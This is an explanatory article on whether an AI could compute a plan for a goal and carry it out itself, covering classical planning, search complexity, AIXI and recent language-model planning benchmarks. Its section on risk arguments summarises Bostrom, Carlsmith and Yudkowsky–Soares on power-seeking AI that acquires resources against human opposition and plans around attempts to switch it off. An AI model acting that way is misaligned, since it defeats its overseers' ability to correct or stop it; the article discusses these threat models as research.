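# Could an advanced AI predict a plan that achieves a stated goal and then carry it out by itself?

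## What exactly is the claim?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions ahead of time by predicting their results. Route finders plan journeys, and chess programs plan moves. Many arguments about whether advanced AI could be dangerous start from a machine that can take a goal, work out how to achieve it, and carry out that plan without a person doing any of the steps.

The idea is nearly as old as the field. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, described a "reasoning program" that looks for a strategy it can prove will solve its problem and, on finding one, executes it. Proof is a lot to ask outside mathematics, so a more practical version of the claim uses probability. Write P for the goal proposition, meaning the statement about the world that the plan should make true, and write a for a sequence of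 actions. Then the claim is that a machine could do this:

```
best_a = argmax_a Pr( P | do(a) )
execute best_a
```

For each sequence of actions, the system works out how probable P would be if it performed that sequence. It then performs the one that would make P most probable.

### A truck, a package and two cities

Suppose a truck is in London and a package is in Leeds. The truck can be in either city, and the package can be in either city or in the truck, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 possible states. The three actions are driving to the other city, loading and unloading. Loading works only when the truck and the package are in the same city, and unloading works only when the package is in the truck. An action that doesn't work leaves the state unchanged. The goal proposition is "the package is in London", which is true in two of the six states.

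A plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches that depend on what the system observes. The shortest plan that works here is drive, load, drive, unload. P has probability 1 under that plan and 0 under the other 80 of the 3⁴ = 81 four-step sequences that the three actions can form, so the formula selects that plan.

The system needs a world model to get those probabilities. A world model is whatever the system uses to predict what would happen if it took a given action. In the example, the world model is the rules above. McCarthy and Hayes listed questions that an intelligent machine should be able to answer from its model, though "not always correctly", including what would happen if it took a certain action.

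A system can also reach the goal without writing out a plan. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every situation, and for the truck it fits in a small table:

| Truck | Package | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| London | Leeds | drive |
| Leeds | Leeds | load |
| Leeds | in the truck | drive |
| London | in the truck | unload |
| London | London | none |
| Leeds | London | none |

If somebody takes the package back out of the truck in Leeds, a system following the four-step plan still drives the empty truck to London, while one following the table loads the package again. Nobody can write a table for every situation a real truck might meet, but a system can get much the same benefit by replanning, which means acting for a while, observing the result and planning again from there.

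### What "do" means

The "do" in the formula is notation from the study of cause and effect. It means that we set the action rather than observe it.

Suppose one road joins the two cities, clear on six days in ten and closed all day on the others. A dispatcher reads the traffic report each night and sends the truck out at dawn only when the road will be clear. In the firm's records, every dawn departure ends in a delivery, so the probability of P, given an observed dawn departure, is 1. But a dawn departure does not clear the road. If the system orders one every day, whatever the report says, the package arrives six days in ten, and Pr(P | do(dawn departure)) is 0.6. A planner needs the 0.6, but a system that had learned only which events go together in the records could easily give 1 instead.

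Suppose there is also a back road, which is open on half of all days whether or not the main road is open. A fixed plan succeeds with probability 0.6 if it uses the main road and 0.5 if it uses the back road. A plan with a branch (take the main road if it is open, and otherwise take the back road) succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The formula always selects a sequence of actions, even if the best one has only a one in a hundred chance of achieving the goal. So the claim also requires that the selected plan's chance of success be high and that the system's estimate of that chance be about right. For example, a truck planner whose world model treats the main road as always open would give its plan a 100% chance of success, even though the truck would deliver on only six days in ten.

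### Karnofsky's loop

A programmer's version of the formula appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited phone conversation followed by several weeks of emails. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was questioning the work of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that warned about advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a co-founder of Skype, was defending it. Karnofsky sketched the kind of system he had in mind in a few lines of code, which come to this:

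```
build a utility function from the user's request
for each action in the list of all possible actions:
    predict the outcome of the action from the data
    score that outcome with the utility function
    if the score beats the best so far, keep this action
report the action kept
```

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It is more general than a goal proposition P, which it can represent by assigning 1 to every outcome in which P is true and 0 to every other outcome. The expected score of an action a is then 1 × Pr(P | do(a)) + 0 × (1 − Pr(P | do(a))), which equals Pr(P | do(a)). With these scores, the loop computes the formula if it averages the scores wherever the outcome is uncertain.

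Karnofsky's loop ends in "report". His comparison was Google Maps, which gives directions and leaves the driving to the driver. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, turned the comparison into a pair of two-step descriptions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A "tool" then summarises the calculation for the user, while an "agent" executes the action. The claim at issue here is the agent version. (Whether the tool version would be much safer is disputed: Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* allows it only a slight advantage.)

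Even the line that predicts outcomes is ambiguous. In a comment on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread that reproduces this part of the essay, one reader asked which action the "do" applies to. The system could be predicting what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the computation outputs it. In the truck example, the first is "the driver goes to Leeds" and the second is "the screen shows *go to Leeds*". The predicted outcomes differ once the driver has reasons to ignore the screen.

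### Five components

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, disagreed in a 2012 reply. He called four components of the loop "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet explained how they would work.

The system first has to understand the goal. If somebody types "get this to London", it has to turn the words into a proposition it can test, which includes deciding whether a depot at Heathrow counts. It also needs a world model. In the truck example the rules supplied one, but a real system has to get it from somewhere. Finally, it has to search for a plan. Karnofsky's loop runs through all possible actions, which is fine for 81 sequences but hopeless for most problems of interest, so a real planner needs a way to find good candidates without trying everything.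 Even perfect prediction doesn't provide one, which Yudkowsky illustrated with the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a given series of turns will do, yet by his account it took some thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves every position in at most twenty moves.

His last component was the explanation to the user. A four-step plan with a truck needs no explanation, but the basis for a chess computer's pawn move may be a tree of billions of positions, which no one can read.

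Execution is a fifth part. The loop could leave it out because the loop stops at a report, but a machine that acts has to make the truck move, notice when the loading has failed and respond. Tallinn suggested that this part was trivial and could be handled by adding a "master function" that keeps querying the predictor and acts on the answers. Karnofsky's answer was "Probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send packets of data will not necessarily accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. Their disagreement is partly about an empirical question, which is how much acting requires beyond planning. If it requires little, a machine that plans well is most of the way to one that gets things done, but otherwise there could be a long gap between the two.

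A system can have some of the components without the others. McCarthy and Hayes described a second program, the "Missouri program", which does no searching. A person gives it a proof that some strategy will work, and the program checks the steps and then acts. The components also need not be separate pieces of software. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome, but says that real systems won't have a separate module for each. Predicting well can itself take planning, for instance when the prediction depends on an experiment that someone has to design and run. The five components are therefore best read as jobs that have to be done somewhere in the system.

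### Three strengths of the claim

People who argue over whether AI can plan often have different tasks in mind. The claim has three versions, which vary in strength, and "by itself" means something different in each.

The weakest claim is about planning in a fully described formal problem, such as the truck example. A person has written down every state, every action and its effects, and the goal, and executing the plan amounts to updating a few symbols, so most of the remaining work is search. "By itself" means only that nobody gives the program hints while it searches. Chess and Go also count, even though they have an opponent, because the rules fix every legal reply.

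The claim of middle strength covers open-ended work that takes days or weeks in the real world. Suppose a freight firm asks the system to move everything in the Leeds warehouse to London by the end of the month. Nobody has listed the possible states in advance, so the system has to find out what is in the warehouse, hire trucks, spot the pallet with the wrong address and cope when a driver falls ill. Here "by itself" means that no person fills in missing steps or repairs mistakes between the request and the result. People can still carry out parts of the plan, as the drivers do, and the system uses money, accounts and permissions that its owner has granted. The claim assumes that other people may be slow or careless but are not trying to make the system fail.

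The strongest version of the claim concerns goals that take years to achieve, against opposition from people who respond to what the system does. Let P be "this firm carries most of the freight between Leeds and London ten years from now". Rivals cut their prices, a regulator opens an inquiry, and the owner considers switching the system off. The world model now has to predict people who are trying to predict the system, and who will change course once they see its first moves. In this version, "by itself" also means without the continuing consent of those who could stop the system, so it would have to acquire money, computing power and access, and keep them while others try to take them away.

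### Where arguments about risk use the strongest version

Where it matters most to the argument, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and holds that this skill could serve almost any final goal. The takeover the book warns of would require a planner that could take control of the world's resources despite human resistance, not just solve well-posed problems.

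*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest definitions. A system does what Carlsmith calls "agentic planning" if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to form plans that serve them, and then carries out those plans. A system that only generates plans, for example by continuing the prompt "here is an excellent business plan", qualifies only if it does so to promote its own objectives. Carlsmith does not require the system to run anything like the loop or to maximise expected utility. It only has to be close enough to a model-based planner that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it is one.

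By this standard AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, counts as an agentic planner and a thermostat doesn't. Agentic planning alone therefore isn't enough to support the argument about risk, so Carlsmith adds two conditions. The system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and it must have "strategic awareness", meaning a world model good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game of Go. The danger Carlsmith describes comes from systems that meet all three conditions and end up in an adversarial relationship with humans who don't want them to succeed. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

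In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). The book's online supplement illustrates steering with Stockfish, a chess program that forces the game towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". Switching the program off isn't a chess move, so Stockfish's world model doesn't represent it. A system that fitted the strongest version of the claim would have to predict an attempt to switch it off and plan around it.

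None of these arguments requires every capable AI to be a planner of this kind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) acknowledges debate over whether sufficient cognitive ability must bring agency, but considers it likely that people will choose to build increasingly agentic systems as capabilities advance.

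## How does a machine search for a plan, and how hard is the search?

Before a program can search for a plan, somebody has to describe the problem in a form it can compute with. The classical form comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. A state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which must be true for the action to work, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is also a set of facts, and a plan succeeds if all of them are true at the end.

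In the truck example, the initial state is {truck in London, package in Leeds}, the goal is {package in London}, and one of the actions looks like this:

```
load in Leeds
  preconditions:  truck in Leeds, package in Leeds
  makes true:     package in truck
  makes false:    package in Leeds
```

To predict an action's effects, the program checks the preconditions, adds the new facts to the set and deletes the old ones. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses a formal version in which an action whose preconditions fail leaves the state unchanged, as in the truck example.

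Most planners now read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which allows variables in action descriptions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) gives the example of a "drive" action that takes any truck from any city to any connected city. A person writes the action once, and the planner fills in the names of the truck and the cities. With 10 trucks and 10 cities that are all connected to each other, that one description covers 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 separate actions.

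### Searching forward

The simplest search starts from the initial state, applies every action, and does the same from each new state until it reaches one that contains the goal. In the truck example, it finds the plan after trying three actions in each of four states, for a total of 12 predictions. This is far less work than testing 81 four-step sequences, because most sequences lead back to a state the search has already reached.

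Remembering states helps only when there are few enough to remember. With 10 trucks, 10 cities and 20 packages, each truck has 10 possible locations and each package has 20, because it can be in any city or on any truck. That makes 10¹⁰ × 20²⁰, or about 10³⁶, states, which is too many to remember, so the planner has to choose which ones to look at.

A standard way to choose is an algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star"). It gives each state it reaches a score:

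```
f(state) = g(state) + h(state)
```

Here g is the cost of reaching the state, and h, called a heuristic, is an estimate of the remaining cost. A* always continues from the state with the lowest f.

For a drive from Leeds to London, h can be the straight-line distance to London. Sheffield is about 35 miles from Leeds by road and 140 miles from London in a straight line, so its score is about 175. Newcastle, which is in the wrong direction, scores about 100 + 250 = 350. The best route is about 200 miles long, so A* finds it without exploring the roads beyond Newcastle.

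The straight-line distance to a destination is never longer than the distance by road. If a heuristic never overestimates in this way, A* is guaranteed to find an optimal plan. Many planners accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. If a planner multiplies such a heuristic's estimate by 1.5, for example, it usually looks at far fewer states, and the route it finds is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

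A planner can get a heuristic for a STRIPS problem by solving an easier version in which actions never make anything false. In the easier version of the truck example, the truck is in both cities once it has driven to Leeds, so "drive, load, unload" is enough, giving an estimate of three steps when the real plan takes four. Bylander showed that finding some plan for the easier version is quick, but finding the shortest one is hard in general. Planners therefore tend to use any plan they can find for the easier version, even though its length may overestimate the number of steps the real problem needs.

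### AlphaZero

A chess program has to plan for every reply its opponent might make, so it searches a tree of positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions. A program that examined 70 million a second would need more than 10³¹ years to cover them all, so chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is.

In 2017 the strongest programs made that estimate with features designed by human experts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program built at the AI company DeepMind that instead learned to make the estimate. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and gives each move a probability, which indicates how promising the move is. It also produces a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the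 result of the game.

Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many lines of play. At each step, it favours moves that its neural network rates as promising, that have led to good values so far and that it has not tried often. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the position's value, and AlphaZero includes that estimate in the averages for the moves that led there. It then tends to play the move it has tried most often in the simulations.

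The network starts out random and learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself. Training adjusts the value to match how the games ended, and the move probabilities to match those the search produced. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined about 70 million. In 100 games AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. These position counts exaggerate how much computation AlphaZero saved, because its large neural network needed much more computation per position than Stockfish's method did. AlphaZero also ran on four specialised chips, and much of the work had moved from the search to the training, which used 5,000 more chips just to generate the games.

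The same algorithm also beat leading programs at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. Only the algorithm is general, since Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. They also gave AlphaZero the exact rules, so it did not have to learn a world model.

### Splitting a plan into stages

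Suppose a planner has 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps. That makes 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years to test them all. But if the plan consists of four independent stages of five steps each, every stage has only 100,000 sequences. The same computer could test all 400,000 in less than a millisecond.

Splitting a plan into stages works only if the planner knows what state each stage should end in, and if no stage undoes another's work or uses up something a later stage needs, such as money or fuel.

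A looser split can still help a lot. Suppose the planner has narrowed the right end state for each of the first three stages to 100 possibilities. It can search each later stage from all 100 starting states, then join the best pieces. That means checking 100,000 + 3 × 100 × 100,000 = 30.1 million sequences, still far fewer than 10²⁰. But each state has to include everything that matters later. If the remaining budget matters, "package in Leeds with £50 left" and "package in Leeds with £500 left" are different states, and 100 may no longer be enough.

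A well-known example of a bad split is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three blocks. C is on top of A, and B is next to them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, and only one block can be moved at a time. A planner can solve it by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Trying to finish one part of the goal before considering the other causes trouble. A planner that puts A on B first must take it off again before it can move B, and one that starts by moving B onto C leaves A underneath both.

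A better way to split the problem is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, which Bylander points out is always possible. No block moves more than twice, so 100 blocks need at most 200 moves and almost no search. But finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general.

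### How hard the general problem is

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. The time can be enormous because the computer can keep reusing the same memory.

For example, in one puzzle, you start with 60 switches in a row, all off, and want them all on at once. You can turn on a switch only if every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. The moves follow the order of counting in binary, so the only plan that never repeats a state has 2⁶⁰ − 1 steps. Carrying it out at a million steps a second would take more than 36,000 years, although each state fits in 60 bits of memory. No solvable STRIPS problem with 60 facts needs a longer plan, because a longer plan would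 repeat a state, and the planner could cut out the loop.

"Complete" means that planning is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Bylander showed how to translate the workings of any computer with limited memory into STRIPS actions, so a planner that was fast on every STRIPS problem could solve every other problem in PSPACE quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a planner exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. *Complexity of Conditional Planning*, a paper on plans with branches, explains that problems complete for a larger class, EXP, are provably intractable.

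*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Even a correct refutation would not make planning easy. It would mean that one famous logic problem can be solved in less than exponential time, but that could still be far too long.

STRIPS planning is hard even without uncertainty. Bylander's theorem assumes that the planner knows the whole initial state, that actions always work as described and that any plan that reaches the goal is acceptable. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. It becomes somewhat easier if actions never make facts false, because then a plan never needs more steps than there are facts. But the truck example doesn't meet that restriction, because driving the truck out of London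 makes it false that the truck is in London.

When actions have random results, the difficulty of planning depends heavily on how much the planner can see. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies problems in which the planner has a list of all the states and knows how likely each action is to lead from one to another. If the planner can always see the current state, it can find the best policy in a time that grows only moderately with the number of states. If it sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete even for a fixed number of steps. The best next action may then depend on everything the planner has observed so far, and two possible observations at each of 20 steps give about a million possible histories. Requiring the policy to be small makes the problem easier but still not easy, according to *The Complexity of Optimal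 Small Policies*.

In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999), Madani, Hanks and Condon studied whether a plan exists whose chance of success is above a given threshold, a question very close to the formula Pr(P | do(a)). They proved that the question is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), explains that this result requires that there be no limit on the plan's length and that the planner have only probabilistic information about the state.

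A program could test longer and longer plans until it found a good enough one, but if there were none it might run forever. This can happen even in a small world. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) proves that a closely related problem is undecidable for one fixed machine with only 11 states. A deadline removes the difficulty in principle, because it leaves a finite number of plans to test. Real planners have deadlines, so in practice the number of plans is a bigger problem for them than undecidability.

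### AIXI, an ideal planner that no computer can run

With unlimited computing power, a machine could solve chess and Go by exhaustive search. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked how such a machine could handle problems like driving a car, where nobody supplies the rules. One proposed answer is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

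Roughly speaking, AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives more weight to worlds with simpler programs, and it adjusts the weights as observations come in. It chooses each action like this:

```
a_1 = argmax  Σ  max  Σ  ...  max  Σ  (r_1 + ... + r_m) · ξ(e_1...e_m | a_1...a_m)
        a_1  e_1 a_2 e_2      a_m e_m
```

The a's are actions, the e's are what AIXI perceives after each one (including a reward r), and m is the last step. The symbol ξ stands for the weighted mixture of all the possible worlds. The sums average over what AIXI might perceive, and each "max" picks the best action given what AIXI has perceived by then. The same calculation gave the 0.8 in the example with two roads. To pursue a goal proposition P, AIXI could receive a reward of 1 when P becomes true and 0 otherwise.

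No computer can run AIXI. Hutter's own account, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described it as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a program could get closer and closer to it by running longer. Leike and Hutter showed that even this was too optimistic for the original definition, partly because two actions can be exactly equally good and no finite calculation can reliably detect the tie. If AIXI only has to choose an action within some small margin of the best, a program can approach its choices in the limit, but nobody can tell how long the program has to run.

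AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its initial weights are badly chosen, although adding deliberate exploration can help (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews these results). Even so, Genewein and colleagues treat this kind of universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. It is incomputable because it has to do as well as possible across every computable world, whereas a freight planner only has to do well in ours.

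### Does "hard in the worst case" mean "impossible in practice"?

The hardness theorems are about methods that must solve every problem of a certain kind, including the one with 60 switches. They apply to people as much as to machines, yet people still plan journeys and build bridges.

Rubik's Cube, which Yudkowsky used as an example in his reply to Karnofsky, shows how a solver can find a plan without a perfect heuristic. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and there is no simple way to calculate how many moves apart two of them are, which a perfect heuristic for A* search would have to do. Many children can still solve it. The usual beginner's method completes one layer at a time with memorised sequences of turns. Many of these sequences disturb the finished layers and then restore them, so the solver can treat each layer as a separate stage. The solution might take 100 moves when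 20 would have been enough, but the method works from every position.

Yudkowsky thought a general planner would be in a similar position. It could find a good plan but not the best possible one, and which plan it found would depend partly on what its methods made easy to find. The 20-move method took years of research. From this he concluded that a machine meant to find better plans than humanity has found would need to be able to do that kind of research, and that faster hardware alone would not be enough.

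Existing planners are good at many problems whose general form is PSPACE-complete. Corrêa and colleagues tested three classical planners on 360 difficult tasks, some of which involved hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The planners solved 204, 227 and 234 of them, typically within seconds on a single processor core. The best language models now solve about as many. Each planner solved all 45 tasks about running elevators but only 17 to 22 of the 45 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which one wrong push can make the goal unreachable.

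Worst-case hardness matters more when somebody has deliberately made a problem hard. If a planner's goal is to read a file encrypted with a 128-bit key, a machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The planner might do better another way, such as finding an unencrypted copy or persuading the owner to open the file. The theorems about search don't rule that out, because the goal is to read the file and not to guess the key.

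In all of these cases, success depends on finding structure that makes most of the search unnecessary. People wrote the facts and actions for the classical planners and designed their heuristics. AlphaZero found much of the structure by itself, but only because it had exact rules and could play an unlimited number of practice games against itself. A system that has to empty a warehouse in Leeds by the end of the month has neither exact rules nor unlimited practice.

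## Can language models find plans?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by training on a large amount of it. Given a problem in a prompt, the model writes out a plan a word or so at a time, without the list of states or search algorithm that a classical planner uses. To write a plan that works, it has to track what each action changes and look far enough ahead to avoid dead ends. But because its training text contains many plans, it can easily produce something that looks like a plan but fails partway through.

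### The negative results of 2022 to 2024

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, became the best-known sceptic. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he described language models as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it. He thought language models worked like a huge but unreliable memory, and saw nothing in their training that would produce principled reasoning.

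Tests by his group supported him. In 2023 Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. Its block-stacking problems, known as Blocksworld, have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The models' plans often looked plausible but failed when a program simulated them.

Language models did much worse when the researchers disguised the problems by replacing the names in them. In the truck example, the action "load in Leeds" might become "vq7 in k2", with matching changes everywhere else. Disguising a problem doesn't change which plans work, and a classical planner solves the disguised version as before. Some early language models solved none of the disguised problems, which suggested that they had relied on familiar words rather than on the effects of the actions.

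Several attempts to improve language models' planning failed, according to the review *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026). Prompting a model to reason step by step helped in Blocksworld only if the prompt was narrowly tailored to the problem. Asking a model to criticise its own plans made the plans worse, while using a reliable external checker improved them.

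In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, which builds on this. The language model suggests a plan and a separate program tests it. If the plan fails, the model tries again with the program's feedback in its prompt. The model can also help to turn a loosely worded request into a formal problem. A bad suggestion wastes only time, because no plan leaves the system until it has passed the test.

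By then AI companies had begun to release reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with a classical planner. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, each solved 63.4% of the problems, the best result among the language models. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.1%.

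### Language models against the best planners

Corrêa and colleagues released the first version of their comparison in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The problems are far larger than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

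Each model received the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or write a program to find the plan. A validator called VAL then simulated the plan. A problem counted as solved only if every action was possible at its point in the plan and the goal was true at the end.

GPT-3.5, from the family behind the original ChatGPT, solved none of the 360 problems. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for an elevator, had 1,729 steps.

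| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Making sandwiches for children with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Running an elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
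| Delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | **234** | **245** | **231** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-problem lead depends on the choice of domains. It did best on the sandwich and spanner problems, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, and it solved only about half as many rover problems as the planner Scorpion Maidu. Without the sandwich problems, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201, so it is fairer to call the two about equally good.

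Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, which hurt performance far less than it had with earlier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. GPT-5 went from solving 205 to 152, and GPT-4.1 went from 20 to none.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often identified four of the disguised domains from their structure alone: blocks, floor tiles, Sokoban and package delivery. It could then have drawn on what it had learned about those puzzles in training. But the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven both in those four domains, from 104 to 97, and in the four it never identified, from 141 to 134. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, its total should have fallen much more in the domains it didn't recognise.

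Meaningless names can still make a weaker model much worse at planning. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems while replacing a growing share of the names with meaningless ones. The model solved 27 problems with the original names and 16 when every name was meaningless. It never declined to answer, but it wrote more actions that were badly formed or impossible in the current state.

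The newer models may succeed partly because they have learned methods that avoid most of the search. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often starts by putting every block on the table, the method that Bylander described. The prompt did not include this instruction.

Planning with language models takes far more computing power than classical planning. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that solved only 157 of the problems, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. Language models also don't guarantee that they will find a plan if one exists, or that a plan they find is valid or as short as possible. Classical planners remain much better at finding the shortest plans.

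### Do language models still need an outside checker?

The new results contradict the claim that language models can't find plans, but the models' plans still need to be checked. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and the program VAL identified which plans were valid. Without such a program, someone given a plan of several hundred steps would have no guarantee that it worked.

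*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (February 2026) still calls the planning capabilities of language models "contested" and restates Kambhampati's case for outside checkers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026) says it is uncertain how larger models and longer reasoning affect planning. It distinguishes the ability to work out whether a single action is possible and what it changes from the ability to reason about the whole space of states. The second includes noticing that every plan in the truck example must at some point put the package in the truck. A model could predict single steps well but still be poor at seeing where a long sequence of them leads.

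Another approach is to use the language model to build a planner. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards models that write a solver for a whole family of problems. People can verify the solver and then run it with little computation. A freight firm could have a model write one delivery planner and use it every morning instead of asking the model for a new plan. The question is what a machine can do, so a language model that writes or calls a planner counts as much as one that works alone.

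### Goals that no plan can reach

Suppose the truck is in London, the package is in Leeds, and every road out of London is permanently closed. A classical planner would try each action, find that none of them changed anything, and report that no plan exists. A language model needs another way to tell that no plan exists.

In a 2026 study, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether language models recognise impossible tasks. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them impossible, and checked the answers against PDDL versions that the models didn't see. The models could answer that a task was unsolvable, but they did so in fewer than 10% of their attempts at the impossible ones. In an earlier test, a preview version of o1 recognised 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems. Newer models may do better, because the four in the 2026 study included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a lightweight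 model that is now well out of date.

This weakness matters because the claim requires a system to estimate its own chance of success fairly accurately. A system that confidently offers a plan for every goal will badly overestimate that chance whenever the goal is impossible.

The same study compared writing a whole plan in advance with choosing actions one at a time in a simulator. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks by planning in advance, but no combination solved more than 40% one step at a time. Choosing step by step should never be harder, since a model can write the whole plan first and then follow it. But the models mostly acted without checking the current state, and a single impossible action ended the attempt. Elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as much text as a direct request and brought no clear gain.

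The weakest version of the claim is true in practice for fully described problems. Classical planners could already solve many large problems without help, and a general-purpose model not designed as a planner can now match them on hundreds of difficult problems. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since that comparison, so its totals probably understate what models can do now.

### Plans with many requirements

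Most people who want a plan, such as a rota, a delivery round or a hiring plan, describe it in ordinary language rather than PDDL and list the requirements it must meet. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models and model settings on 467 tasks of this kind. Each description contains all the information the model needs, and each task has a checklist for grading the answer.

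GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied 92% of the checklist items on average but produced a completely correct plan for only 63% of the tasks. Even a small chance of missing each requirement makes a plan with many requirements likely to fail. If a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each requirement, it would meet all six requirements of a plan 61% of the time and all 15 requirements of a longer one 29% of the time. GPT-5.4 actually fully solved 40% of the tasks with 15 or more checklist items.

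About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's failed plans contained a wrong calculation or assignment, such as a scheduling error. Another 15% left out a requirement, and 11% didn't reflect how earlier decisions had changed the situation.

Another language model did the grading, which may have made long checklists look harder than they were. A grader that wrongly rejected one item in a hundred would fail about 14% of perfect plans on a 15-item checklist.

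Training can improve this kind of planning. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller model on 300 of their tasks, rewarding it for plans that passed the checks. After training, it completely solved 47% of TravelPlanner, a separate set of travel-planning problems, up from 29%.

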